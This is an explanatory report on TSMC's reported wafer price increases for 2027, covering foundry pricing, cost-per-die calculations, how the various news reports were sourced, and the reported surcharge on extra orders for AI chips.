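# TSMC's planned chip price increases for 2027

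## How chips are made to order and priced

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest manufacturer of chips that other companies design. It reportedly plans to charge its customers up to 10% more from the start of 2027. The effect on the price of a phone or an AI server is not obvious, because TSMC mostly sells processed wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. It does not publish its wafer prices, and the wafer accounts for only part of the finished product's cost.

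### What a foundry sells

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. TSMC (2025) dates the "pure-play" foundry to its own founding in 1987. A pure-play foundry sells no chips under its own name, so customers can give it their designs without helping a competitor. The customers are chip designers, which pay for engineers and software but leave the factories to someone else. LaPedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, names AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia among them. The cost of the factories is enough to explain this arrangement. TSMC's budget for plant and equipment in 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the company's July call with analysts.

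In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. It puts the yearly capacity of its factories at the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers. Customers based in North America brought in 75% of 2025 revenue, according to TSMC (2026). heise's *Chip manufacturing* calculates from TSMC's results for the end of 2025 that about 85% of revenue came from processing wafers into chips and most of the rest from advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one component.

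TSMC has nearly three-quarters of the foundry market by revenue. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for the Chinese foundry SMIC. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) describes that share as a record. Focus Taiwan also reported TrendForce's annual figures, in which TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* gives a similar estimate of 73% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 65% two years earlier. Both estimates measure revenue across all kinds of chips. A price increase would therefore raise TSMC's share even if it sold the same number of wafers, and the overall share does not show how many other foundries could make a particular product.

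### From a design to a packaged chip

The designer's engineers lay out a circuit according to the foundry's rules, which specify the shapes its machines can print. They send the final layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry then makes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

Production starts with a blank wafer, usually 300 mm (12 inches) across. Machines project a mask's pattern onto the surface, etch it, and add or remove other material. They repeat this with the next mask for dozens of layers, which takes months. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical chips, each called a die. Testers check the dies, and a saw separates them. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

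A bare die is fragile and has no way to connect to a circuit board, so it goes into a package. Packaging a simple chip is cheap, but AI processors need much more complex packaging. With TSMC's CoWoS method, a single component holds several processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that an AI processor reads from. The packaging and the memory are costs on top of the wafer price.

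### Process nodes, and which of them count as advanced

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (28nm, 7nm, 3nm), and newer ones have smaller numbers, fit more transistors in the same area and use less power for the same work. The numbers used to match a physical dimension on the chip, but now they are best read as model names.

Each node includes a family of related processes. TSMC describes its 4nm process as an enhanced version of 5nm, and heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports that the company counts 4nm chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, in its 5nm generation. Many AI chips therefore fall outside the newest nodes.

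On the July call, Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, defined advanced technology as 7nm and below. Older nodes count as mature, including 12nm and 16nm, even though 16nm already uses the FinFET, the upright, fin-shaped transistor that TSMC kept through 7nm, 5nm and 3nm. US export controls treat 16nm logic chips as advanced, so "advanced chips" may refer to different products in a trade story than in TSMC's accounts.

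The table shows the share of TSMC's wafer revenue from each node. Huang presented the latest figures on the October call. 张 published a Chinese transcript of the call in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%，全年增速上调至44%，考虑在美进一步扩产*.

| Node | Full year 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3nm | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| 5nm (with 4nm) | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |
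| All advanced nodes | 74% | 77% | 79% |
| All mature nodes | 26% | 23% | 21% |

TSMC also divides its sales by use. High-performance computing (HPC), which covers AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips, including some not used for AI, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphones made up 21%, and cars and connected devices 4% each. These are shares of total revenue, including packaging, while the node figures are shares of wafer revenue alone, so the two sets cannot be combined exactly.

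Mature nodes look small in this table partly because their wafers are cheap. They account for a larger share of wafers than of revenue. But if wafers still bring in about 85% of revenue, as heise calculated for late 2025, mature nodes earned TSMC roughly $8 billion of its $46.7 billion third-quarter revenue.

### From the wafer price to the cost of a chip

The customer pays for the whole wafer and can use only the dies that work. Hence:

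cost per good die = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield)

The usual approximation for the number of dies, with d for the diameter of the wafer and S for the area of one die, is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. On a 300 mm wafer, a large AI die of 800 mm² gives about 88 minus 24, or 64. A die of 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor, gives 640. That is ten times as many dies, though each is an eighth of the area, because small dies waste less of the edge. Real counts are slightly lower, since the saw needs a narrow lane between dies.

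Large dies also have lower yields, because a speck of dust ruins the die it lands on and a larger die is more likely to be hit. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty part of a die and selling the rest as a lower-end model.

Now suppose that the wafer costs $20,000 and that 40 of the 64 large dies work. Each good die costs $500. If TSMC raises the wafer price by 10%, to $22,000, each good die costs $550, which is also 10% more. The two percentages match for any die on any node, because the wafer's price doesn't affect how many dies fit on it or how many of them work. But yield can improve over the same period, as it often does in the early years of a node. If 44 dies work instead of 40, the higher yield offsets the price increase, and the designer again pays $500 per good die.

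The cost of the finished product rises by a much smaller percentage than the wafer price. If the $500 die goes into a component that costs $5,000 to build, including memory, packaging and testing, silicon is 10% of the cost, and a 10% rise in the wafer price adds $50, or 1%. In general, the percentage rise in a product's cost is the percentage rise in the wafer price multiplied by silicon's share of that cost.

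The price the buyer then pays for the component depends on the designer's margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, so a component that costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000 has a gross margin of 75%. A designer that passes on only the extra $50 raises its price by 0.25%, but to keep its 75% margin it has to add $200, or 1%. It might do that if its customers have little bargaining power, or absorb the $50 if it has strong rivals.

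The same arithmetic applies to TSMC, whose gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 66.4%. If the company raised every price by 10% and its costs stayed the same, which they will not, the margin would rise to about 69.5%.

### How TSMC and its customers agree on a price

TSMC does not publish a price list. It negotiates privately with each customer, and the price depends on the node, the product, the volume and how important the customer is to TSMC. Two companies may therefore pay different amounts for wafers from the same production line. The main round of talks usually takes place once a year, months before the new prices take effect, so talks on January 2027 prices would fall in the middle and later part of 2026.

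Planning starts long before those talks. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the call that LSEG transcribed that a new technology takes more than five years to develop and bring to high-volume production, so TSMC knows its customers' product plans several years ahead. Wei said that each customer tells the truth about its own demand, but that the forecasts taken together are not accurate. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, builds to meet it, and divides the output among customers. When capacity is short, the volume a customer can secure may matter to it as much as the price.

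A customer that dislikes TSMC's offer cannot quickly switch to another foundry. Design rules differ between foundries, so a layout for TSMC's 3nm process cannot be manufactured on Samsung's. The designer would have to redo much of the work, make test chips and wait for capacity. Wei put the whole process at about five years. He has an interest in making switching sound slow, but the technical obstacles are real for the newest nodes. They are smaller for older nodes, where more foundries offer comparable processes.

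In an undated interview published by In Practise, a research service, someone on the buyer's side says that price matters more at mature nodes because buyers have more suppliers to choose from. The contract price there was a "not to exceed" ceiling, and the two sides met every quarter to try to agree on a lower price. The buyer planned for a fall of about 2% a quarter, or nearly 8% over a year. A company that had budgeted for that fall and instead faced a 10% rise would pay about 19% more than planned.

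One interview is not enough to establish what Nvidia or Apple agrees with TSMC, and the pattern may well come from a time when demand was weaker than in 2026. But it was reasonable to expect prices to fall as a node aged, because by then the foundry has paid for its machines and has had years to improve the process. The interviewee put a wafer at 28nm or older below $3,000 and one at 12nm to 16nm around $4,000, far less than the $20,000 in the example above.

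Because the contracts are secret, outsiders often use an average price, calculated by dividing TSMC's wafer revenue by the number of wafers it ships. That average rises when TSMC raises prices, but it also rises when customers move from 7nm to 3nm, even if no price changes. The table above shows how quickly customers have been making that kind of move. A higher average in 2027 will therefore not by itself prove that TSMC charged anyone 10% more for the same wafer.

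## What was reported, by whom, and how firm it is

Public knowledge of TSMC's 2027 prices comes from unnamed people who spoke to a few journalists. Nikkei Asia published the fullest account on 21 July 2026, and most later articles repeat it. Other outlets had been reporting increases since the start of June, but they did not all agree on the size or start date of the increases.

### June: increases as far back as 7nm

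At the start of June, reports of a price increase concerned only 3nm. SemiMedia's *TSMC may raise 3nm prices* (1 June 2026) cited industry sources who said that TSMC was considering an increase of as much as 15% in the second half of 2026 and could add another 5% to 10% in 2027 if demand stayed strong.

Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported a much broader increase on 23 June. Tim Culpan, the journalist behind the newsletter, had spoken to several people over the preceding months. They said TSMC had told clients to expect higher prices on every advanced node, including 7nm. Advanced nodes brought in about 75% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and 3nm alone brought in 25%, so the increase would cover about three times as much of TSMC's business as the 3nm increase clients had feared. Some clients also expected higher prices on older nodes,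 but Culpan reported this only as their belief.

Culpan's sources gave conflicting figures, mostly between 5% and 10%, which suggested the increase varied by customer, node and product. They also said some increases had already begun, and that TSMC had told other clients to allow for them in their purchase orders. Culpium therefore estimates the financial effect from the second half of 2026, on close to $70 billion of sales.

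Wccftech's *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* repeated the story without sources of their own, and each changed it slightly. Wccftech called 7nm a mature node, although TSMC counts it as advanced. Tom's Hardware said the increase included legacy products, which Culpan had not established.

### July: the mature-node notices and Nikkei's figures

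The Taiwanese press published firmer news about mature nodes in mid-July. Several chip designers told Economic Daily News that TSMC had recently notified them of higher prices from January 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026). This would be TSMC's first increase on those nodes in more than three years. The newspaper estimated a single-digit percentage increase and expected TSMC to settle final prices in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) repeated the news two days later.

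Nikkei Asia's exclusive covered both advanced and mature nodes. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) relays Nikkei's figures in detail, and *TSMC to Raise Prices for Advanced and Mature Processes* (Seo, 2026) gives the same figures and the dates of the talks.

| What Nikkei Asia reported | Figure or date |
|---|---|
| Base increase on advanced nodes | 5% to 10%, depending on customer and product |
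| Surcharge on extra HPC orders | A further 10% to 15% |
| Increase on mature nodes (12nm, 16nm, 28nm and older) | Up to 10%, less for some products |
| Talks with customers | June to July 2026 |
| New prices take effect | Start of 2027 |

The base increase applies to a customer's ordinary wafer price. The extra-order surcharge is added to that increase, but only for HPC chips that the customer orders beyond the volume first agreed.

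Nikkei's sources said the talks had finished in July, while Economic Daily News expected final mature-node prices only in the fourth quarter. Both may be right, because Seo says the finished talks were with major customers. TSMC may have settled with its largest clients in the summer and left talks with smaller chip designers until the autumn.

Culpium's dates are harder to reconcile with Nikkei's. TSMC may have raised some prices during 2026 and planned another round for 2027, in which case a customer charged 10% more each time would end up paying 21% above the old price. Or there may have been a single round that came later than Culpium's sources expected. Nikkei's account favours a single round, because it says TSMC delayed the increase until 2027 to give customers time to prepare, and both outlets reported a range of 5% to 10%. But Economic Daily News also wrote in July that TSMC was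 continuing to raise prices at 3nm. At that node, at least, some customers were probably paying more before the 2027 increase, and a 10% rise in January would be only part of their increase since early 2026.

### Where the 25% figure comes from

On the day Nikkei's article appeared with "up to 10%" in its headline, Tom's Hardware published one with "up to 25%". The two figures come from the same information. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* cites nobody but Nikkei, and reaches its total by adding the highest surcharge to the highest base increase:

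10% + 15% = 25%

That assumes TSMC calculates both percentages from the old price. If it applies the surcharge after the base increase, the highest total is 26.5% (1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265) instead of 25%, and the lowest is 15.5% instead of 15%. It is unclear from Nikkei's figures, as other outlets relay them, which method TSMC uses, but the difference is small compared with the width of the ranges.

On these figures, only HPC wafers ordered above a customer's agreed volume could cost 25% more. Customers that keep to their agreed volume would pay at most 10% more, as would any customer on a mature node. Tom's Hardware specifies in the article that the 25% applies to "some services", but a reader who saw only the headline could easily take it for the top of TSMC's general increase.

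### Which outlets had their own sources

Most of the coverage repeats other reports, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how well supported the figures are. Culpium, Economic Daily News and Nikkei Asia each had their own sources. Tom's Hardware, Wccftech, TechNode and TrendForce's news service summarised other outlets, as did TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, published on 22 July.

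Accounts differ on whether Reuters had its own sources for the plan. Its short item of 21 July summarized Nikkei's article. The reporters, Kalia and Shah, credited the figures to Nikkei, "citing multiple sources", and added only a reply from a TSMC spokesperson. A week later, the Swedish trade site Evertiq reported in *Reuters: TSMC planerar prishöjningar* (2026) that two people with knowledge of the negotiations had described the plan to Reuters itself.

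There is some reason to believe Evertiq. Its article gives the number of sources and states that the advanced-node increase covers nodes below 6nm, and neither detail could have come from the 21 July item. Reuters often expands a short item when its reporters find their own sources, and it may have done so here. However, the Reuters page that Evertiq links to has the date 21 July and the words "nikkei asia reports" in its address, and the reasons and dates Evertiq gives are all Nikkei's. Other retellings also contain small errors. TechSpot, for instance, wrote of "internal discussions" where Nikkei had reported negotiations with customers.

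Reuters probably spoke to two people, but the evidence for this is second-hand, and the two may have already spoken to Nikkei. The 6nm boundary is also doubtful. Culpium and Nikkei both included 7nm in the increase, and TSMC's 6nm process is a variant of its 7nm process. An increase that stopped short of 6nm would therefore spare a group of products that brought in 14% of wafer revenue in 2025.

Culpium and Nikkei separately reported the price increase on advanced nodes, and Economic Daily News and Nikkei separately reported the one on mature nodes. If Reuters had its own sources, they confirmed both increases. The surcharge on extra orders is the least corroborated of the three changes because it comes from Nikkei alone. It does not appear in the reports by Culpium, Economic Daily News or Reuters, or in Evertiq's account of what Reuters learned. There is no particular reason to doubt it,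 since Nikkei's sources seem to have known the talks well and only the customers concerned would hear about a term like this.

Bank forecasts fall in the same range. Before Nikkei's article, Nomura expected increases of 5% to 10% at 2nm, 3nm and 5nm, according to a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times relayed by TrendForce. J.P. Morgan expected 8% to 10% on advanced nodes in 2027. These forecasts add less support than they seem to, because bank analysts talk to the same suppliers and chip designers as journalists do, and a range of 5% to 10% was already in print by June.

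The sources may also have had their own reasons to talk. A chip designer that plans to raise its prices benefits if its customers have already read that TSMC is charging more. The figures could still be right, but a source with this motive might quote the upper end of a range.

### TSMC's response

TSMC has not confirmed any of the figures. Its spokesperson told Reuters on 21 July that the company does not comment on pricing and that its pricing strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* also says that TSMC declined to confirm or refute Nikkei's report.

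Others read more into the reply. In *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, Sohail (2026) used the phrase in a headline as the spokesperson's description of the decision to raise prices, as though TSMC had admitted it and was defending it. Culpan had received the same statement a month earlier and called it "a tacit admission".

The phrase "strategic, not opportunistic" is too old and too general to confirm the reported increases. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), on 15 January, finance chief Wendell Huang told analysts that pricing would "remain strategic, not opportunistic". The word "remain" suggests that the phrase was already standard. TSMC also gave the same reply to two reports that disagreed on timing. Culpium's sources said that increases had already begun, while Nikkei's said that they would start in 2027, so the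 reply cannot confirm both.

The lack of a denial is also weak evidence that the reports are true. A company that refuses to discuss prices responds the same way to true and false reports, because if it denied only the false ones, people could infer that the others were true.

TSMC executives' own statements are better evidence. On 4 June the chief executive, C.C. Wei, told the annual shareholders' meeting that he "would like to" raise prices, and Huang told the BBC the same day that he did not rule it out, according to Culpium. On the July earnings call, Tom's Hardware reported, Wei said that TSMC does not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, as memory makers had done. These remarks show that management wanted higher prices but rejected a drastic increase. They are consistent with a rise of 5% to 10%, but equally consistent with 3% or 15%.

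### The November notices

On 20 November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* reported that chip designers were receiving notices of wafer price increases of 10% to more than 20% for 2027. The article links to a 17 November Commercial Times story about designers in Taiwan, who expect the higher costs to take effect in the first quarter. This appears to double the figure Nikkei had reported for mature nodes.

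TechSpot, however, attributes the notices to "TSMC and other contract manufacturers" and does not give a separate range for TSMC. The headline is likely to confuse readers because it combines the 20% figure with a separate report that TSMC is asking some customers to pay cash for orders above a credit limit. That report came from the Chinese site Kuai Keji and is unrelated to the size of the price increase.

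TrendForce forecasts that prices across the foundry industry will rise 5% to 20% in 2027, but foundries other than TSMC could easily account for the upper part of that range. TrendForce expects the steepest increases on 8-inch wafers, which foundries use for processes much older than 28nm. The 12nm, 16nm and 28nm nodes that Nikkei named run on 12-inch wafers, where TrendForce expects the increase to vary by node. According to Economic Daily News, the Taiwanese foundries UMC, PSMC and Vanguard had also each raised mature-node prices several times before TSMC sent out its July notices. TrendForce put the average increase across foundries between the first and second quarters of 2026 at 5% to 15%.

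A Taiwanese chip designer that buys from several foundries could therefore receive notice of a 10% increase from one and more than 20% from another. The November range is best read as covering the whole industry, with TSMC probably near the bottom, so it is not a good reason to replace Nikkei's figure of up to 10% for TSMC's mature nodes.

TSMC may have revised its plans and asked for more than 10% on certain products after seeing what its competitors could charge. Economic Daily News reported in July that TSMC would set its mature-node prices in the fourth quarter, which is when these notices went out, and some of them came from TSMC. To confirm a revision, a report would have to give the increase in TSMC's own notices for a named node, separately from other companies' increases.

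## The 5% to 10% increase on advanced nodes

The base increase will affect most of TSMC's large customers because it applies to their ordinary orders. In the third quarter of 2026, wafers made up about 85% of TSMC's revenue and advanced nodes made up 79% of wafer revenue, which put advanced wafer sales at an annual rate of about $125 billion. At the same volume, a 5% to 10% increase would add roughly $6 billion to $12.5 billion a year.

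### Which nodes and which customers

The increase extends to 7nm, which caught customers off guard, according to a Wccftech headline. The previous year's increase covered only the 5nm, 4nm and 3nm families, according to *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, a 2025 Tom's Hardware article based on a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes.

TSMC has made 7nm chips since 2018, and buyers usually expect an old node to get cheaper. But on the October earnings call, C.C. Wei said that TSMC was shifting capacity between 7nm, 5nm and 3nm and converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers, according to 张's transcript. If some 7nm machines could help make more expensive wafers, TSMC has less reason to sell 7nm wafers cheaply. This is an inference from how TSMC runs its factories, and TSMC has not given it as a reason.

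It is not clear which customers will pay 5% more and which 10%. For 2026, DigiTimes reported that TSMC would charge 5% more for smartphone processors, 7% more for CPUs and 10% more for large AI and HPC processors. Customers that bought both older and the newest nodes might get special terms, which would help TSMC keep its older factories busy. Those that bought only the newest nodes would pay the full increase.

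If TSMC has kept this pattern for 2027, a phone-chip designer that also buys 28nm wafers for simpler parts would pay close to 5% more, and a company that buys only 3nm wafers for AI processors would pay close to 10% more. Order size and existing contract terms probably matter too. SemiMedia's *TSMC to raise prices for 2nm process, demand soars with AI growth* (2025) named both as factors in the 2026 increase at 2nm.

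### Why customers heard in July about prices for January

According to Nikkei, the wait of about six months gives customers time to prepare. ICTbusiness' *TSMC Set to Raise Prices by 10 Percent in 2027* adds that TSMC does not usually raise prices suddenly. Wei said in July that TSMC avoids sudden, drastic increases because customers could not survive them in their markets, according to 钛媒体's *台积电：不会因市场供应吃紧就突然大幅调价*.

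The notice is useful to a chip designer because a wafer spends months in production, and the designer may have to quote prices to phone or server makers before the chips exist. Hearing about the increase in July rather than December lets the designer include the extra cost in its 2027 quotes instead of absorbing it on deals it has already signed.

Still, TSMC may not have delayed the increase. The 2026 increase also took effect on 1 January, and news of it was circulating by November 2025, so a January start looks normal. And if Culpium's sources were right that some clients were already paying more by June 2026, those clients did not get the extra time.

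### The yearly increases since 2026

TSMC reportedly told its advanced-node customers in late 2025 to expect higher prices every year from 2026 to 2029. SemiMedia attributed this to industry sources on 30 December, and Mishra's *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026* described the same four-year plan. If so, the 2027 increase would be the second of four. Customers would have known it was coming, but not its size or that it would include 7nm.

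Estimates of the 2026 increase changed before it took effect. DigiTimes had reported 5% to 10%. In mid-November, SemiMedia's *TSMC to raise sub-5nm wafer prices by up to 10% in 2026* (2025) gave 8% to 10% for nodes below 5nm. By the end of December, SemiMedia expected only 3% at 3nm and a single-digit increase at 2nm. Its range for advanced nodes as a whole was 3% to 10%, the same as Mishra's.

The figure for 3nm fell from at least 8% to 3% in about six weeks. The November sources may have been wrong, or TSMC may have settled for less by the end of the talks. Either way, it seems sensible to treat 10% as a ceiling for 2027 rather than the increase a typical customer will pay.

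The 15% at 3nm that SemiMedia reported in June 2026, with 5% to 10% to follow in 2027, would be a much larger increase. Leodex's *TSMC signals gradual chip price hikes* gives the same figures but names no source for them. The two steps would compound:

1.15 × 1.05 = 1.2075

1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265

A 3nm wafer would cost about 21% to 27% more in early 2027 than in the first half of 2026. Including the 3% increase from January 2026, it would cost about 24% to 30% more than in 2025.

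The 5% to 10% increase that SemiMedia expected in 2027 matches Nikkei's base increase in size and date, so the two reports probably describe the same increase and shouldn't be counted separately. The 15% rumoured for 3nm may have been an early, exaggerated version of the increase that Culpium reported three weeks later, which was smaller but covered every advanced node. TechNews' *台積電漲價！範圍將涵蓋所有先進製程，漲價原因則是因為這個* (2026) supports this reading, since it contrasts the 3nm rumour with what TSMC had told customers. Alternatively, TSMC may have treated 3nm separately because it was so short of capacity there.

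The table shows how much depends on the reading. It starts from a 3nm wafer that cost $20,000 in early 2026.

| Reading of the reports | Total increase by early 2027 | New wafer price |
|---|---|---|
| One increase of 5% to 10%, in January 2027 | 5% to 10% | $21,000 to $22,000 |
| Two increases of 5% to 10%, one in 2026 and one in 2027 | 10% to 21% | $22,050 to $24,200 |
| 15% in late 2026, then 5% to 10% in 2027 | 21% to 27% | $24,150 to $25,300 |

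The single increase is the simplest reading for most advanced nodes, though probably not for 3nm. The full 15% has the weakest support of the three.

TSMC's results do not settle the matter. A 15% increase paid by every 3nm customer throughout the third quarter of 2026 would have added about 1.3 percentage points to TSMC's gross margin. The margin fell by 1.3 points from the previous quarter, and the company blamed the cost of starting up 2nm production. That cost could have hidden the effect of a price increase. Many of the wafers TSMC delivered that quarter must also have entered production before July, possibly at the old price.

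### Estimated wafer prices

In 2025, Tom's Hardware published the most complete list of estimates, though it calls the prices rumoured. The last two columns below are calculated from that list.

| Node | Rumoured wafer price | Added by a 5% to 10% increase | Added by moving from the node above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm | $10,000 | $500 to $1,000 | – |
| 5nm | $16,000 | $800 to $1,600 | $6,000 |
| 3nm | $18,000 to $20,000 | $900 to $2,000 | $2,000 to $4,000 |
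| 2nm | $30,000 | $1,500 to $3,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

Mishra, writing around the end of 2025, also put a 2nm wafer at about $30,000, citing industry estimates. The two figures may share a source, so their agreement is weak support. Only the price at the older end of the list can be checked independently. Tom's Hardware lists 28nm wafers at $3,000, and the buyer In Practise interviewed put wafers at 28nm or older just below that.

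These prices are also somewhat out of date. The list pairs each price with roughly the year its node entered production, so some may be launch prices, and all predate the 2026 increase. A $20,000 3nm wafer would have risen to $20,600 after a 3% increase, and to about $23,700 if TSMC then added the full 15%. Large customers may pay less than these figures.

The last column matters more to many designers than the yearly increase does. A company that moves a product from 3nm to 2nm pays 50% to 67% more for each wafer, at least five times the largest base increase. A 2nm wafer holds more transistors, so the same circuit takes up less space, but the die would have to shrink by a third or more to keep the cost per chip unchanged. Designers often use the extra room for new features instead, so the die stays about the same size and the higher wafer price makes each chip more expensive.

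Many of them will make this move around the time the increase takes effect. TSMC expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张. SemiMedia reported that Apple had reserved more than half of the initial 2nm capacity for its A20 phone processors, and that Qualcomm and MediaTek might have to use the remaining capacity or wait for a later version of the process. If a company making this move sees its wafer spending jump in 2027, most of the jump may come from the new node.

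### The added cost of a phone processor

A phone processor of about 100 mm² shows what these percentages come to in dollars. About 640 such dies fit on a wafer. TSMC does not publish its yields, so assume that 80% of the dies work:

640 × 0.80 = 512 working dies

At $30,000 a wafer, each working die costs $58.59. A 10% increase raises the wafer price to $33,000 and the die cost to $64.45, so the processor costs about $6 more.

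| Node and wafer price | Cost per working die | Added by 5% | Added by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm at $16,000 | $31.25 | $1.56 | $3.13 |
| 3nm at $20,000 | $39.06 | $1.95 | $3.91 |
| 2nm at $30,000 | $58.59 | $2.93 | $5.86 |

DigiTimes reported that TSMC charged phone customers the lower end of its range of increases for 2026. If it does so again, the 5% column is the better guide, and even a 2nm processor costs only about $3 more. Moving a die of the same size from 3nm to 2nm adds $19.53. On the most expensive interpretation of the 3nm reports, prices rise 15% and then another 5% to 10%, which adds about $8 to $10 to the 3nm processor.

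The result depends only slightly on the assumed yield. At a 60% yield, the 10% increase at 2nm adds $7.81 per processor, and at 90% it adds $5.21.

The 10% increase would add about $6 to the cost of each processor, which is less than 1% of the price of an $800 phone. A company buying wafers for 100 million processors would pay about $590 million more. Apple puts its processors into its own phones and can spread the cost over the whole device. A designer that sells processors to phone makers would have to charge about $12 more for each one to preserve a gross margin of 50%. Raising prices may be difficult in 2027, since Wei said in October that higher component prices were still affecting consumer and price-sensitive markets.

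### Prices by factory location

TSMC's wafer prices also depend on where it makes the wafers. SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports that Wei described pricing as flexible on the October 2026 call and said it would vary by place of production and by technology. SETN paraphrases the remark and gives no figures. Each node already has its own price, but varying prices by technology would also allow TSMC to raise 2nm by a different percentage from 7nm. Pricing by location matters to customers that want chips made in the United States.

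In 2025 Tom's Hardware put the premium for chips from TSMC's Arizona factory at roughly 15% over Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that making chips in the US costs 5% to 20% more. Her range is wide enough to suggest that the premium varies by product.

DigiTimes reported that the 2026 increase would apply equally at every site. Tom's Hardware added the highest increase, 10%, to the 15% premium for Arizona production and concluded that a chip made in Taiwan in 2025 would cost 25% more if its designer moved it to Arizona in 2026. Since the two percentages compound, the total is closer to 26.5%.

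The same percentage increase at both sites in 2027 would leave the Arizona premium at 15% but widen the gap in dollars. At the rumoured prices, a 5nm wafer costs $16,000 in Taiwan and $18,400 in Arizona, and a 10% increase would widen the difference from $2,400 to $2,640. Wei may have meant only this, or he may have meant that TSMC will raise its Arizona prices by a larger percentage. The company has a motive to do so, because it expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years.

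The difference will affect more products once TSMC starts making 3nm chips at its second Arizona factory, which it plans to do in the third quarter of 2027. With a 15% premium and a 10% increase, a wafer that now costs $20,000 in Taiwan would cost $25,300 in Arizona. The phone processor would cost $49.41 from Arizona and $42.97 from Taiwan, so making it in Arizona would add more to its cost than the 2027 increase. But the 15% is an estimate from 2025, when TSMC's Arizona production was limited to the 5nm generation, so the premium at 3nm may be different.

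## The surcharge on extra orders for AI chips

The 10% to 15% surcharge on extra orders, which only Nikkei's sources have described, would mostly affect AI companies, which keep needing more chips than they planned for. C.C. Wei said in October that customers were still raising their demand, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

It is unclear what TSMC would count as an extra order. Tom's Hardware describes it as capacity beyond a customer's original volume requirements, while Newsquawk's *TSMC (2330 TT) is reportedly set to raise prices* mentions only "additional" orders. Neither report gives the period over which TSMC measures volume or says whether each node has its own limit. If a designer gave up 2,000 wafers at 5nm and ordered 2,000 more at 3nm, its total would stay the same, so it would pay the surcharge only if TSMC counts node by node.

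### The cost of an extra wafer

The table shows the possible prices of a wafer that costs $20,000 before the increase, under either way of combining the two percentages.

| Type of order | Lowest new price | Highest new price |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed volume, base increase only | $21,000 (5%) | $22,000 (10%) |
| Extra order, percentages added | $23,000 (15%) | $25,000 (25%) |
| Extra order, percentages compounded | $23,100 (15.5%) | $25,300 (26.5%) |

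Few customers would pay these higher prices on all their wafers. If the percentages are added, a customer's average increase is:

average increase = base increase + (extra share of wafers × surcharge)

A customer that buys 80% of its wafers at the base increase and 20% as extra orders therefore pays 7% more overall at the low end (5% + 0.2 × 10%) and 13% more at the high end (10% + 0.2 × 15%). If the surcharge is applied to the already increased price, the totals are 7.1% and 13.3%.

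| Ordered beyond the agreed volume | Extra share of all wafers | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5% to 10% |
| A quarter more | 20% | 7% to 13% |
| Half as much again | 33% | 8.3% to 15% |
| Twice the agreed volume | 50% | 10% to 17.5% |

Even a customer that doubles its order pays well under 25% more on average. The surcharge would bring TSMC much less money than the base increase. HPC sales ran at about $127 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that came from extra orders, the surcharge would add roughly $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion a year, compared with $6 billion to $12.5 billion from the base increase on advanced nodes. TSMC may care more about how the surcharge changes customers' ordering than about the revenue.

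### Why forecasts come out too high

In a shortage, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need. A chip designer that needs 8,000 wafers and expects TSMC to fill only 80% of its order will order 10,000. If every customer does this, orders exceed real needs by 25%, and TSMC may build factories that later stand idle.

Wei gave a kinder explanation on the July call, according to LSEG's transcript. He said customers' honest forecasts, put together, are "not a truth" because a chief executive's job is to be aggressive. Forecasts can add up to more than actual demand even when no one exaggerates. Two designers competing for the same cloud company's business may both include it in their plans, though only one will win it.

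A surcharge on late orders gives customers a reason to forecast carefully and early, because those that forecast too little have to pay it. It discourages inflated orders only if customers also lose money on wafers that they agreed to take and turn out not to need. If customers could cancel for free, they would do best to agree to the largest volume they could imagine, and they would never pay the surcharge.

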